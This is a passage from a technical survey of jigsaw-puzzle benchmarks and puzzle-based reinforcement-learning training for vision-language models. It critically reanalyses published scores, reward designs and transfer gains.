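| April 2026 | GPT-5 Mini | 76.0% |
| April 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.0% |
| September 2026 | GPT-5, reasoning step by step | 78.0% |
| September 2026 | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 44.7% |
| October 2026 | Qwen3-VL 4B | 84.0% |
| October 2026 | Qwen3-VL 32B | 62.0% |
| October 2026 | Molmo 2 4B | 79.3% |
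| October 2026 | Molmo 2 8B | 58.7% |

Scores have clearly risen since 2024, but with two options they look better than they are. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest among m options. Its score is then

k + (1 − k)/m,

so a score of 78% with two options means that it knew the answer 56% of the time. The commercial models in the table date from 2025 at the latest, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

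Another experiment by Janjua and colleagues shows that the task requires little beyond matching seams. A program compared the strip of pixels beside the hole with the facing strip of each candidate, on both the left and top sides. It combined measures of structure, edges and colour into a similarity score between 0 and 1, giving four scores per question. The researchers added these scores to the prompt as text, so a model mostly had to notice which candidate scored higher. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy rose from 76.0% to 91.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 78.0% to 96.7%, nearly as high as people's.

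In another test, the models received two pictures, each with one of the candidates pasted into the hole, roughly as a person would try pieces in a physical puzzle. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved to 88.0%, but GPT-5 Mini dropped to 66.0%. So the pixels along the seam contain the evidence needed to answer, but these models don't extract it reliably, even when the two sides are already touching.

### Five tasks from 1,100 photographs

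BLINK's jigsaw covers one small skill, while Lyu and colleagues wanted their 2025 benchmark to have a series of tasks leading from seeing to reasoning. They filtered CC3M, a large collection of captioned pictures, by resolution and shape to get about 10,000 candidates. Two people then picked 1,100 of these, discarding pictures that were blurry, had no clear structure, or had details too small to make out after cutting. The researchers tested 24 models zero-shot, nine commercial and 15 open.

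Four of the five tasks use question types described earlier: finding a missing piece, locating a piece, judging whether two pieces touch, and ordering four pieces. For the hard version of the missing-piece task, Lyu and colleagues chose the wrong candidates using CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text that can also measure how similar two pictures are. In the fifth task, anomaly detection, the program divides a picture into a 2×2 grid and may rotate or mirror one of the quarters. The model must decide whether anything has changed and, if so, which quarter and how.

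Gemini-2.5-Pro did best on every task. The table gives its scores on all 1,100 pictures and on the 220 that people also answered.

| Task | Ability it is meant to test | Chance | Gemini-2.5-Pro, all pictures | Gemini-2.5-Pro, subset | People, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing piece, easy | Spatial understanding | 25.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Missing piece, hard | Spatial understanding | 25.0% | 97.2% | 96.4% | 100.0% |
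| Locating a piece, two holes | Spatial localisation | 50.0% | 78.8% | 77.7% | 95.5% |
| Locating a piece, four holes | Spatial localisation | 25.0% | 61.1% | 56.8% | 91.4% |
| Connection between two pieces | Adjacency reasoning | 33.3% | 59.4% | 57.3% | 93.2% |
| Rotated or mirrored piece | Detecting a local change | 28.1% | 70.0% | 71.4% | 97.3% |
| Order of four pieces | Multi-step reasoning | 25.0% | 73.6% | 70.9% | 97.7% |
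| Average | | 30.2% | 77.1% | 75.8% | 96.4% |

The averages overstate the models' ability because they count the two versions of the missing-piece task separately, and these are by far the easiest questions. On the easy version, 14 of the 24 models score at least 95%. On the other five rows, Gemini-2.5-Pro averages 68.6% instead of 77.1%, and GPT-4o averages 48.2% instead of 60.7%. Random guessing would average 32.3% on those rows.

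The human scores come from three participants, and Lyu and colleagues don't report individual results. Every human score they report is a whole number of correct answers out of 220, such as 205 on connections. If each participant had answered every question, the averages would rarely all be whole numbers, so the participants may have divided up the questions or agreed on joint answers. The gap between people and models on the harder tasks is much too large to depend on how the human answers were collected.

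Gemini-2.5-Pro got 97% on Lyu and colleagues' hard missing-piece questions but only 78% on BLINK's, even though BLINK offers two candidates instead of four. Part of the reason may be how much of the picture the model sees. Lyu and colleagues show the whole photograph with a white area to fill, while BLINK shows three tiles, and the correct tile touches them on only two sides. BLINK's wrong candidate also comes from the same photograph, so it tends to share the correct tile's lighting and colours. Calling either score a measure of "spatial understanding" hides how much small changes to the question can affect it.

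The connection task is the hardest for Gemini-2.5-Pro after correction for guessing. By the formula above, its corrected score is about 39%, compared with 65% on the order task. Yet Lyu and colleagues class the connection task as single-step reasoning and the order task as multi-step reasoning. The order task may be easier partly because four pieces contain more information than two, but its answer options also reduce the reasoning required.

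All the pieces are cut without gaps, so the seam cue is always available. In the connection task, two neighbouring quarters share a seam half as long as the picture's width or height, which is more than enough for the column-comparing programs of the 2010s. Failure on this task is therefore better evidence of difficulty comparing edges than of difficulty understanding the scene. Li and colleagues later objected that square cuts can also be ambiguous, though Lyu and colleagues had tried to remove ambiguous pictures.

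### Choosing an order or writing it out

On the 220-picture subset, Lyu and colleagues also ran the order task without the four answer options. The best model score, again from Gemini-2.5-Pro, fell from 70.9% to 30.0%. The human score fell from 97.7% to 94.1%.

Lyu and colleagues attribute the drop without answer options to the loss of a prompt for self-correction. When options are given and the model's first answer is not among them, it looks at the pieces again and revises the answer. They conclude that without options, the models have trouble building a coherent chain of spatial reasoning. The self-correction is probably real, since they show an example of it, but a solver that never rechecked its answer would also show a large gap, just by eliminating wrong options when they are given.

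The following calculation, which is not in their paper, gives the details of the earlier example of a solver that is certain of one piece, here the top-left one. The solver is right 1/6 of the time when it writes out the order and about 71% of the time when it chooses from options.

Five of the 23 wrong orders also have the right piece at the top left, so the solver can't cross them out. The probability that k of the three randomly drawn wrong options survive is

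P(k) = C(5, k) × C(18, 3 − k) ÷ C(23, 3),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For k = 0, 1, 2 and 3 this gives 816, 765, 180 and 10 chances in 1,771. The solver then has k + 1 options left, so it is right with probability

(816 + 765/2 + 180/3 + 10/4) ÷ 1,771 = 71.2%.

Nearly half the time, one known piece is enough to identify the correct option. The same method works for other kinds of partial knowledge.

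| What the solver knows | Writing the order out | Choosing from four options |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.2% | 25.0% |
| The top-left piece | 16.7% | 71.2% |
| One piece lies directly left of another | 25.0% | 81.6% |
| The cells of two pieces | 50.0% | 93.5% |
| *Gemini-2.5-Pro, measured* | 30.0% | 70.9% |
| *People, measured* | 94.1% | 97.7% |

Gemini-2.5-Pro's scores don't match any single row, presumably because it has more information about some pictures than others. A solver that can finish 18% of the puzzles, place only the top-left piece in 70% and place no pieces in the remaining 12% would score about 30% and 71% on the two versions. Other mixtures fit as well, so this doesn't show how the model works. It does mean that the whole 41-point gap could arise from the same information about the pictures in both versions.

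Asking a model to write out the order therefore better measures how often it can reconstruct the whole picture. If a test needs answer options, for example because models keep breaking the answer format, the wrong ones should be closer to the correct order. Each could be the correct order with one pair of pieces swapped. The solver that knows only the top-left piece would then score 44% instead of 71%. It could still rule out some wrong options, because only half of the six possible swaps leave that piece in place.

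Answer format matters less when there are only two candidates, but it still has an effect. *Binary Verification for Zero-Shot Vision* (2025) gave GPT-4o the BLINK jigsaw with a third option, to reject both tiles, to keep it from choosing the more plausible tile without checking whether either one fits. GPT-4o scored 51.6% in this format and 56.8% when it judged each tile separately as true or false, with an instruction to answer "false" if uncertain. The confidence intervals don't overlap, so the question format accounts for about five points on identical pictures.

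### Does understanding come before reasoning?

Lyu and colleagues correlated the 24 models' scores across tasks and found that models that did well on the missing-piece task also tended to do well on the reasoning tasks. They take this as a sign that spatial reasoning builds on spatial understanding, as it is thought to in people.

A correlation across models is weak evidence that reasoning depends on understanding. Larger and more recent models tend to do better on almost everything, so even two unrelated skills would be correlated. Separating the two explanations would require changing a model's understanding and seeing whether its reasoning changes too, or at least comparing models of similar general ability.

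Models that are good at finding a missing piece can still be poor at putting four pieces in order. Nine models scored above 88% on the hard missing-piece questions, but their scores on the order task ranged from 32% to 74%. Claude-3.5-Sonnet and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Thinking scored almost the same on missing pieces, at 94.6% and 94.7%, but got 35.0% and 64.8% on order.

The missing-piece questions may not test an understanding that all other reasoning depends on. Mistral-Small-3.1 scored 26.9% and 28.6% on them, close to the 25% expected from guessing. On questions about rotated or mirrored pieces, it scored 52.4%, far above chance and almost the same as GPT-4o's 53.2%.

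The number of images in each question may explain it better. The missing-piece task uses five separate images and the order task uses four, and Mistral-Small-3.1 was near chance on both. It scored 4 to 6 points above chance on the locating and connection tasks, which use two images, and did best on the rotated quarter, which it can find within a single image. The model may be bad at handling several images at once, which has little to do with spatial reasoning. Lyu and colleagues mention poor instruction following as a possible cause of the near-chance scores of this model and the two Aya-Vision models.

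Such failures also inflate the correlation. A model that can't handle several images scores at chance on most of the tasks, and a few such models are enough to make the tasks look closely related.

### Does reasoning before answering help?

Lyu and colleagues tested three base models and a reasoning version of each, which writes out intermediate steps before answering. They conclude that the reasoning versions are better at spatial tasks. The table gives each reasoning version's score minus its base model's score, in percentage points.

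| Task | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Kimi-VL-A3B | QVQ-72B against Qwen2-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing piece, easy | +0.7 | +16.7 | −17.7 |
| Missing piece, hard | +2.3 | +5.5 | −23.2 |
| Locating a piece, two holes | +12.1 | +4.9 | −2.2 |
| Locating a piece, four holes | −3.3 | +2.8 | −3.9 |
| Connection | +9.1 | −9.9 | +1.3 |
| Rotated or mirrored piece | −5.4 | +9.1 | +5.4 |
| Order of four pieces | +30.4 | −12.5 | +1.1 |
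| Average | +6.6 | +2.4 | −5.6 |

Only the Gemini pair fits the conclusion well. Only Gemini gained most on the order task, although Lyu and colleagues report that the largest gains came there. Kimi-VL dropped 12.5 points on that task to 20.4%, below chance, which suggests that some of its replies were unusable. QVQ-72B did worse than its base version overall. Lyu and colleagues note this but add that it did better on the reasoning tasks. It did so in three of the five rows, by about one point in two of them.

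Gemini's 30-point gain on the order task is real and large, but some of it may come from ruling out wrong orders more carefully, since working through four options one at a time should help most on this task. Separate figures for the two Gemini-2.5-Flash versions when the models had to write the order out would have helped to settle this, but Lyu and colleagues don't give them.

Reasoning has often lowered models' scores on BLINK's jigsaw. In April 2026, Janjua and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-4B with one worked example in the prompt, and the ordinary version scored 79.3% while the reasoning version scored 64.7%. *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* compares ten models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reason about images. The base model scored 67.3% on the jigsaw. One of the ten matched it, and the other nine scored lower, the lowest at 42.0%.

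Reasoning may not have caused these losses, because further training of any kind can damage skills that the training doesn't exercise. In the same comparison, training on a set of visual questions without a special reasoning method also lowered the jigsaw score, to 59.3%.

Still, reasoning in words could plausibly do little for seams, because the details along a border are hard to describe, and a model that first turns them into a sentence may lose what it needs. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 couldn't answer BLINK's questions from captions alone. Janjua and colleagues also found that asking GPT-5 Mini to describe visual cues in words produced noisy descriptions and lowered its accuracy, though they tested this on depth and on matching points between two views, not on puzzles. If this explanation is right, step-by-step reasoning should help a model keep track of pieces and options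 but do little or nothing to help it compare edges.

### Do larger models do better?

Lyu and colleagues also report that spatial reasoning improves with a model's size, and their averages within model families support this. InternVL3 rises from 57.0% with 8 billion weights to 61.4% with 14 billion, 62.7% with 38 billion and 68.8% with 78 billion, and Qwen2.5-VL rises from 50.4% with 7 billion to 63.1% with 72 billion. The pattern does not hold on every task. On rotated or mirrored pieces, the InternVL3 model with 38 billion weights scored 30.7%, while the smallest one scored 46.8%.

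Saxena and colleagues looked for this kind of reversal in 19 open models from four families, using eight benchmarks. The larger model did better in about three quarters of their comparisons within families. The biggest exception they found was BLINK's jigsaw, where Qwen3-VL with 4 billion weights beat the 32-billion version by 22 points and a 30-billion version by 24, though the 30-billion version uses only about 3 billion of its weights at a time. Molmo 2 with 4 billion weights beat the 8-billion version by about 21 points.

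To see where these gaps came from, they compared each pair of models question by question. The small Qwen3-VL model solved 45 of the 150 puzzles that the 30-billion version got wrong, while the larger model solved 9 that the small one got wrong. The smaller models kept their advantage when the researchers changed the order of the options, so a preference for one letter can't explain it. These runs had reasoning modes switched off. Asking both models in each pair to reason step by step removed many of the reversals across the benchmarks, but 42% of those on BLINK remained.

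These results mean that the trend in Lyu and colleagues' averages can't be relied on for a skill as narrow as matching a seam. They don't show that extra weights make a model worse at puzzles, because models in the same family can also differ in their image networks, training data and fine-tuning, and Saxena and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of size.

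## 2025 to 2026: puzzles as a training reward for vision-language models

Zero-shot tests had shown that vision-language models were bad at puzzles, and in 2025 several groups began training them on puzzles. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and becomes more likely to repeat the attempts that scored well. This had worked best in mathematics and programming, where a program can check an answer. For a question about a picture, a person usually has to write down the correct answer first. A jigsaw doesn't need this, because the original arrangement of the pieces is already known. As in 2015, the groups used this built-in answer for training and hoped that the skills learned would transfer to other tasks. Most of them started from the 3- and 7-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5-VL.

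### From an answer to an update

The model receives the shuffled pieces, usually writes some reasoning, and then gives an order. A program compares this order with the true one and returns a number, the reward. All the groups below update the model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from DeepSeek's work on mathematics in 2024. For each puzzle, the model writes a group of answers, with enough randomness that they differ. If answer i earns the reward rᵢ, its advantage is

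Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

The update makes the words of an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Some groups also add a penalty if the model moves too far from its starting point.

The reward can be all-or-nothing or give partial credit. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Jigsaw Post-Training Improves MLLMs* (MLLM is another name for a VLM), give partial credit. If c of the nine tiles in a 3×3 puzzle are in their correct cells, the reward is

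- 1 if c = 9,
- 0.2 × c/9 if the order uses every tile once but c is below 9,
- 0 if the order repeats a tile or leaves one out.

The model earns another 0.2 for putting its reasoning and its answer in the required format.

Suppose the true order is 4, 7, 1, 9, 2, 6, 3, 8, 5 and the model answers 4, 7, 1, 9, 6, 2, 3, 8, 5. It has swapped tiles 2 and 6 and placed the other seven correctly. It earns 0.2 × 7/9 = 0.156 for the order and 0.2 for the format, for a total of 0.356. If it had written tile 6 in both cells, eight cells would be right, but the order would earn nothing because a tile is repeated. Without this rule, a model could earn a little credit on every puzzle by naming the same tile nine times.

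The table puts the swapped answer in a group of four, all in the right format.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| All nine tiles right | 1.200 | +1.71 |
| Seven right | 0.356 | −0.34 |
| One right | 0.222 | −0.66 |
| One tile repeated | 0.200 | −0.72 |

Training makes the answer with seven right tiles less likely here because the group contains a better one. If an answer with no right tiles replaces the perfect one, the answer with seven becomes the best of the four and gets an advantage of +1.71, the same as the perfect answer had. The factor of 0.2 therefore matters only when a group contains a full solution.

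With an all-or-nothing reward, the four rewards in a group without a full solution are equal, so the model learns nothing from that group. Random guessing almost never solves a 3×3 puzzle, so at the start almost every group would lack a solution. Wu and colleagues report that their model failed to learn 3×3 puzzles without partial credit.

Jeddi, Karaimer and colleagues (2025), in *PuzzleCraft*, reward the share of tiles placed correctly, without a discount, and don't divide by the standard deviation. They also give each puzzle a weight,

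w = 4 × d(1 − d) × √v,

where d is the group's mean reward and v, between 0 and 1, measures how varied its answers are. For jigsaws, v is (M − 1)/(G − 1) if the G answers contain M different orders. The weight is largest for puzzles of medium difficulty on which the model is still trying different things.

Their example uses eight answers to a multiple-choice puzzle with six options, where only one answer is correct. If the seven wrong answers are all the same, the formula gives a weight of 0.20. If they are spread over all five wrong options, the weight is 0.43, although the mean reward is the same. Jeddi and colleagues report that this weighting consistently beats one based on difficulty alone.

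### Learning the puzzle

In the first attempt, *Jigsaw-R1*, Wang and colleagues trained four open models on photographs cut into two halves. Answering directly, the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5-VL improved from 50.4% to 98.9% accuracy at identifying which half lies where. The skill barely carried over to larger puzzles, although they describe it as generalising. The same model named the direction between two pieces correctly 65.9% of the time on photographs cut into three strips and 53.9% on four strips, compared with 50% for guessing. On 2×2 puzzles it scored 14.9%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

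The training task may explain this. A photograph in two halves has only two arrangements, intact and swapped, so a model can solve it by detecting whether the join looks broken, without working out which edges belong together. A solver that could reliably compare edges would score at least 83% on three strips, because two of the three pairs are neighbours and it could guess the last.

In *Agentic Jigsaw Interaction Learning for Enhancing Visual Perception and Reasoning* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the model works in steps. At each step it writes Python code that swaps two tiles, shows the current arrangement, or crops and enlarges part of it, and it sees the result before the next step. The reward is 0.8 for a correct solution plus 0.2 for the right format, minus 0.05 for each step. A wrong solution gets the same deduction as using every allowed step, so the model can't gain by giving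 up early. The model, which has 7 billion weights, first imitated 1,600 solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro, mainly to learn how to write the code, and then practised on 15,600 shuffled 2×2 pictures.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, trained directly on 3×3 puzzles, without code, and for far longer. They chose the task because it was new to the models of the time. GPT-4o and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL solved none of their 100 test puzzles and placed close to 1/9 of the tiles correctly, the share expected from guessing.

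| Training | Model | Test puzzle | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, two halves | 7B | Two halves | 30.1% | 99.2% |
| Same model | 7B | 2×2 | 0.5% | 9.0% |
| Zeng and colleagues, 2×2 in steps | 7B | 2×2 | 9.5% | 82.8% |
| Same model | 7B | 3×3 | 0.4% | 20.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 3×3 | 3B | 3×3 | 0% | 66% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 3×3 | 7B | 3×3 | 0% | 75% |

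The 20.8% overstates how well Zeng and colleagues' model transfers to 3×3 puzzles. It is an average over eight difficulty levels, which start with zero to seven tiles already in place. The model solved 48.0% of the puzzles with seven tiles in place, which need only one swap, but 5.0% of those with none in place. A random shuffle leaves at most one tile in place about 74% of the time. If the levels are weighted by how often a random shuffle produces them, this model and Gemini 2.5 Pro both score about 8%, so the model's lead in the published average (20.8% against 14.6%) comes from the nearly finished puzzles.

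Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that Wang and colleagues stopped training too early. Zhang and colleagues trained for 27,360 steps, compared with 1,000 to 2,000 in *Jigsaw-R1*, and their model still solved fewer than 5% of the puzzles after the first 5,472 steps. Training the larger model took about 2,200 GPU-hours. Their final scores don't establish that the larger model is better, because each is based on only 100 test puzzles and is uncertain by about nine points either way.

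### Reinforcement or worked answers

Supervised fine-tuning can teach the same puzzles with much less computation, by training the model to reproduce supplied answers word for word. Zhang and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on three sets of answers, using the same training photographs, about 22,000 in all. The first set contained only the correct orders. The second added a paragraph of reasoning by GPT-4o, which had been given the solution and told not to state it. The third contained reasoning and answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, with the wrong ones removed.

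They then tested which abilities the models had kept. RefCOCO requires the model to draw a box around an object described in words, DocVQA contains questions about scanned documents, and MMStar and POPE contain general questions about pictures. These are the results for the 7-billion-weight model.

| Training | 3×3 puzzles | RefCOCO | DocVQA | MMStar | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 90.0 | 94.4 | 62.8 | 86.2 |
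| Reinforcement learning | 75% | 89.4 | 94.4 | 64.4 | 86.0 |
| Correct orders only | 80% | 32.9 | 67.1 | 0.0 | 16.3 |
| Orders with GPT-4o's reasoning | 78% | 52.5 | 92.1 | 59.1 | 74.1 |
| Orders with the trained model's reasoning | 81% | 81.4 | 93.5 | 60.4 | 83.1 |

All four methods taught the puzzle about equally well. Supervised fine-tuning on the orders alone took 4 GPU-hours, but it ruined the model's performance on nearly all other tasks.

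Much of this damage is probably to the format of the answers. Random guessing would get some of MMStar's multiple-choice questions right, so a score of 0.0 suggests that the model no longer answers in a format the scoring program accepts. Zhang and colleagues show an example from RefCOCO in which the model returns a list of numbers, as it would for a puzzle, instead of a labelled box.

They trace the difference between the methods to the training text. Suppose the model takes one small training step on a text u. To a first approximation, the log-probability of another text v then changes by

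η × ∇log π(v) · ∇log π(u),

where η is the size of the step, π the model's probability and ∇ the gradient with respect to its weights. The product is the same with u and v exchanged, so training on u affects v as much as training on v would affect u. If a piece of reasoning already looks likely to the untrained model, learning its earlier skills presumably helped make it so. By symmetry, practising that reasoning should then support those skills or at least leave them alone.

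In line with this, the untrained model assigned higher probability to the reasoning from reinforcement learning than to GPT-4o's. During fine-tuning on GPT-4o's text, it assigned less and less probability to its own earlier RefCOCO answers. The "presumably" is the weak step, since a text can be likely for reasons unrelated to drawing boxes around objects.

The experiment is stronger evidence for the claim about the text than for the comparison with reinforcement learning. The three supervised runs used the same settings, so the text explains their different RefCOCO scores of 32.9, 52.5 and 81.4. Reinforcement learning used a learning rate ten times smaller and a penalty for drifting from the original model, and either could account for some of the remaining gap between 81.4 and 89.4. Zhang and colleagues found the same ordering of the three texts when they fine-tuned language models on mathematics.

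The compute-heavy reward training may be needed only briefly. One experiment used reasoning from a model after 5,472 steps, when it could hardly solve any puzzles, with the correct piece orders attached. A model fine-tuned on this text scored 79% on the puzzles and 86.0 on RefCOCO.

Research groups disagree about whether to begin with supervised fine-tuning. In *Jigsaw-R1*, it reduced the later gains from reinforcement learning. Zeng and colleagues found that fine-tuning first on Gemini's solutions raised their model's average on outside tests from 63.9% to 65.2%. Their model had to learn to write code for its moves, unlike the models in *Jigsaw-R1*.

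### What improves outside the puzzle

*SSL4RL* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared a 2×2 jigsaw reward with three other rewards that need no human labels. The table gives the gains from jigsaw training alone, averaged over each group's outside tests. MMBench is a broad set of multiple-choice questions about pictures.

| Training | Model | Outside tests | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, two halves | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 4 | +3.6 |
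| Wang and colleagues, two halves | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 4 | +0.1 |
| Zeng and colleagues, 2×2 in steps | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 9 | +3.1 |
| Wu and colleagues, 3×3 | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 13 | +3.2 |
| Guo and colleagues, 2×2 | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | MMBench | +4.8 |
| Guo and colleagues, 2×2 | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | MMBench | +1.4 |
| Jeddi and colleagues | Qwen3-VL 2B | Several | +2.6 |
| Jeddi and colleagues | Qwen3-VL 4B | Several | +3.0 |
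| Jeddi and colleagues | Qwen3-VL 8B | Several | +1.9 |

Gains are typically about three points, and often smaller for larger models. Guo and colleagues suspect that their puzzles are too easy to teach the 7-billion-parameter model much.

These gains extend beyond spatial questions. Wu and colleagues sort their 13 image tests into three kinds. The average gain is 3.4 points on the eight tests of fine detail, 3.5 on the three spatial tests and 1.7 on the two tests of how words and pictures combine. Zeng and colleagues' largest gains, of 4 to 5 points, came on high-resolution pictures in which the model has to find something small. Closer attention to detail would explain this pattern at least as well as better spatial reasoning would.

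In Guo and colleagues' experiment, jigsaw training raised the 3-billion-weight model's score on MMBench's questions about relations from 41.5% to 74.5%, but this gain probably doesn't reflect better spatial reasoning. Training the model to tell whether two altered pictures came from the same photograph also raised the score, to 73.4%, although that task requires no sense of arrangement and the training lowered the model's MMBench average. Since such different tasks produced nearly the same gain, the original score was probably low for some other reason, such as the way the model answered those questions.

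Wu and colleagues trained each version once, so their results don't show how much scores vary between runs. Zeng and colleagues' extra experiments give a rough idea. Their nine-test average ranged from 64.4% to 65.2% when they changed the reward weights, and from 64.7% to 65.2% when they changed the number of Gemini's solutions. Differences below about half a point therefore mean little, but the 3.1-point gain is well outside this range. Scores improved on all 13 of Wu and colleagues' image tests, which a lucky run would be unlikely to produce, though some of the individual gains rest on few questions. For example, their 6-point gain on MMVP, a test of easily confused pictures, is consistent with a change from 82 to 91 correct answers out of 150.

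Scores also depend on how each group runs a test. The untrained 7-billion-weight model's MMVP scores range from 54.7% in Wu and colleagues' work, which apparently counts questions in pairs, to 78.0% in *Jigsaw-R1*. Gains within one group's table are meaningful, but final scores aren't comparable across groups.

Some of the training pictures also appear in the tests. Zeng and colleagues trained on some pictures from HRBench and RealWorldQA, which account for three of the nine tests, and the two HRBench tests showed some of the largest gains. Guo and colleagues trained on MMBench's pictures. The models never saw the tests' questions or answers during training, but gains on entirely new pictures might be smaller.

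Other training does about as well as training on puzzles. Zeng and colleagues trained one model on 20,000 ordinary questions about pictures and another on 20,000 puzzles, and the models averaged 64.7% and 64.9%. They conclude that puzzles consistently do better, but the difference is within the noise, and the ordinary questions did better by two points or more on two of the nine tests, including one that involves finding small objects. A mixture of the two reached 65.5%. Puzzles are free, which seems a strong enough practical reason to use them even if they are no better.

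Among free rewards, the jigsaw is not the clear winner either.

| Reward, 3-billion-weight model | MMBench | Naming an object from 200 options |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 73.0% | 57.1% |
| Jigsaw, 2×2 | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| How far a picture has been turned | 80.4% | 58.5% |
| Which quarter a patch came from | 80.1% | 67.1% |
| Whether two altered pictures match | 69.3% | 61.8% |

Rotation had already overtaken puzzles for pretraining AlexNet in 2018. On the 7-billion-weight model, the jigsaw reward gave the best MMBench score, but it beat rotation by only 0.2 points. Training on all four rewards together did not clearly beat training on the best single one.

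### Videos, depth and two tasks that failed

Wu and colleagues applied the same idea to videos, cutting each into six clips for the model to put back in order. The average gain over 13 video tests was 2.1 points, with 16 frames per test video. The largest gain, 6.2 points, was on a test of whether a model can tell which way time runs, which is close to the training task.

The 3D version is only loosely a jigsaw. The model sees one photograph of a room with six numbered points and has to order them from nearest to farthest. Training on this task raised its score on DA-2K, a test of judging depth, by 17.1 points and on SAT-Real, a spatial test, by 15.3. The average gain on the other six tests was 2.2 points.

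Two other 3D tasks look much more like spatial reasoning. In one, the model matches photographs of a scene to descriptions of how the camera moved, such as two metres forward and 15 degrees to the left. In the other, it matches photographs to camera positions marked on a view from above. The average gains from these tasks, excluding DA-2K and SAT-Real, were 0.7 and 0.3 points. Wu and colleagues suggest that the base model understands 3D space too poorly to learn anything general from them. Both tasks still raised SAT-Real scores by 13 to 16 points, as much as ordering depths did, so this gain doesn't show that any of the three tasks taught its particular skill.

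### Does the written reasoning matter?

Written reasoning apparently doesn't help much in solving the puzzle. Zhang and colleagues' larger model reached 80% on 3×3 puzzles after learning to write only the nine numbers, compared with 75% with reinforcement learning and written reasoning. GPT-4o's reasoning worked about as well as any other, although GPT-4o could not solve the puzzles itself. So a 3×3 score of 80% doesn't show that a model reasons in several steps, at least not in words.

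On outside tests, models often scored lower when they wrote out their reasoning. In *Jigsaw-R1*, training raised the 7-billion-weight model's score from 65.6% to 72.0% when it reasoned before answering. That 6.4-point gain is much larger than the 0.1 points in the table above, but the untrained model scored 80.0% by answering directly. The training mostly recovered part of the accuracy lost by asking for reasoning. Wu and colleagues trained their model to reason but tested it with short, direct answers, so their gains can't come from better written reasoning during the test.

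A model's reasoning can also disagree with its answer. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to check whether the smaller model's reasoning agreed with its final answer. As training went on, the answers became more accurate but agreed less with the reasoning. Another model, InternVL2.5-2B, increasingly gave only the answer in the space meant for its reasoning.

Jeddi and colleagues measured the same agreement with a different judge, the 72-billion-weight Qwen2.5-VL, and found that agreement tends to rise early in training and decline later. Their weighting of the puzzles reduced the decline, and adding a reward for consistency reduced it further. Accuracy on outside tests improved along with agreement, so reasoning may help when the model actually uses it.

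### Do harder puzzles still teach more?

In 2016, Noroozi and Favaro's network learned better features from longer lists of permutations, as long as the extra difficulty didn't come from ambiguity. Results since 2025 are mixed on whether harder puzzles help. Wu and colleagues got clearly larger gains from 3×3 puzzles than from 2×2, and from six video clips than from four. Zeng and colleagues added 8,000 3×3 puzzles after their 2×2 training and gained 0.4 points, which is within the noise. In *Jigsaw-R1*, larger puzzles helped the 3-billion-weight model when it answered directly. When it reasoned first, it scored 60.9% on outside tests after training on images cut into two halves and 58.8% after training on 2×2 puzzles.

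Guo and colleagues found that 3×3 puzzles transferred worse than 2×2 puzzles, and they suspect that the harder task made the model too specialised. Their all-or-nothing reward may be a simpler explanation, because Wu and colleagues' model failed to learn 3×3 puzzles at all under that kind of reward. In Wei and colleagues' 2018 work, all 362,880 permutations were useful once a single misplaced tile no longer counted as complete failure, which also suggests that the reward was the problem.

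The 2016 work also showed that leaving a gap between the tiles lowers the puzzle score but improves the features the network learns. Wu and colleagues took a similar precaution with videos, trimming 5% of the frames from each end of every clip so that the model couldn't match the last frame of one clip to the first frame of the next. But they cut their photographs edge to edge, as did Zhang and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues. Wu and colleagues' image model could therefore have earned its reward by matching seams alone, and they report no run with gaps to test this.

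## 2026: interlocking pieces and larger grids

The vision-language models trained on puzzles in 2025 worked with square tiles, rarely more than nine per puzzle. JigShape, a benchmark that Li and colleagues published in July 2026, uses interlocking pieces in grids from 4×4 to 16×16 (16 to 256 pieces).

The tabs should prevent most of the swaps between look-alike pieces, such as patches of sky, that make square puzzles ambiguous. Li and colleagues also think coarse grids are too easy, because a model might solve them with a simple trick such as matching edge colours.

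### How the puzzles are made

Li and colleagues started from 23,742 high-resolution photographs, mostly from the free photo site Unsplash. Their program cuts each one into N×N equal cells and, at each inner seam, gives the tab to one of the two pieces at random with equal odds. The tabs are half circles in the middle of the side, all the same size within a puzzle. Each tab carries a bit of the neighbouring piece's picture, so a solver can use the picture as well as the outline to match pieces. Sides on the border of the picture stay flat.

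The program then numbers the pieces at random and draws them in numerical order in the image that the model sees. Li and colleagues kept all the pieces upright because they worried that rotation would make the answer ambiguous, but this makes the puzzles much easier than they look.

The shapes may also not make the answer unique. All the tabs are alike, so sides differ only in whether they are tabs, blanks or flat, and Li and colleagues publish this information for every piece. An interior piece has four sides with two options each, which gives 16 possible shapes. An 8×8 puzzle has 36 interior pieces, so some must have the same shape, and swapping those leaves every tab in a blank.

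This happens on 4×4 puzzles too. The two middle pieces of the top row have the same shape if their left, right and bottom sides all agree, which has a probability of 1/8. The same is true of the middle pairs along the other three edges of the puzzle, so the chance that at least one of the four pairs is interchangeable is 1 − (7/8)⁴, or 41%.

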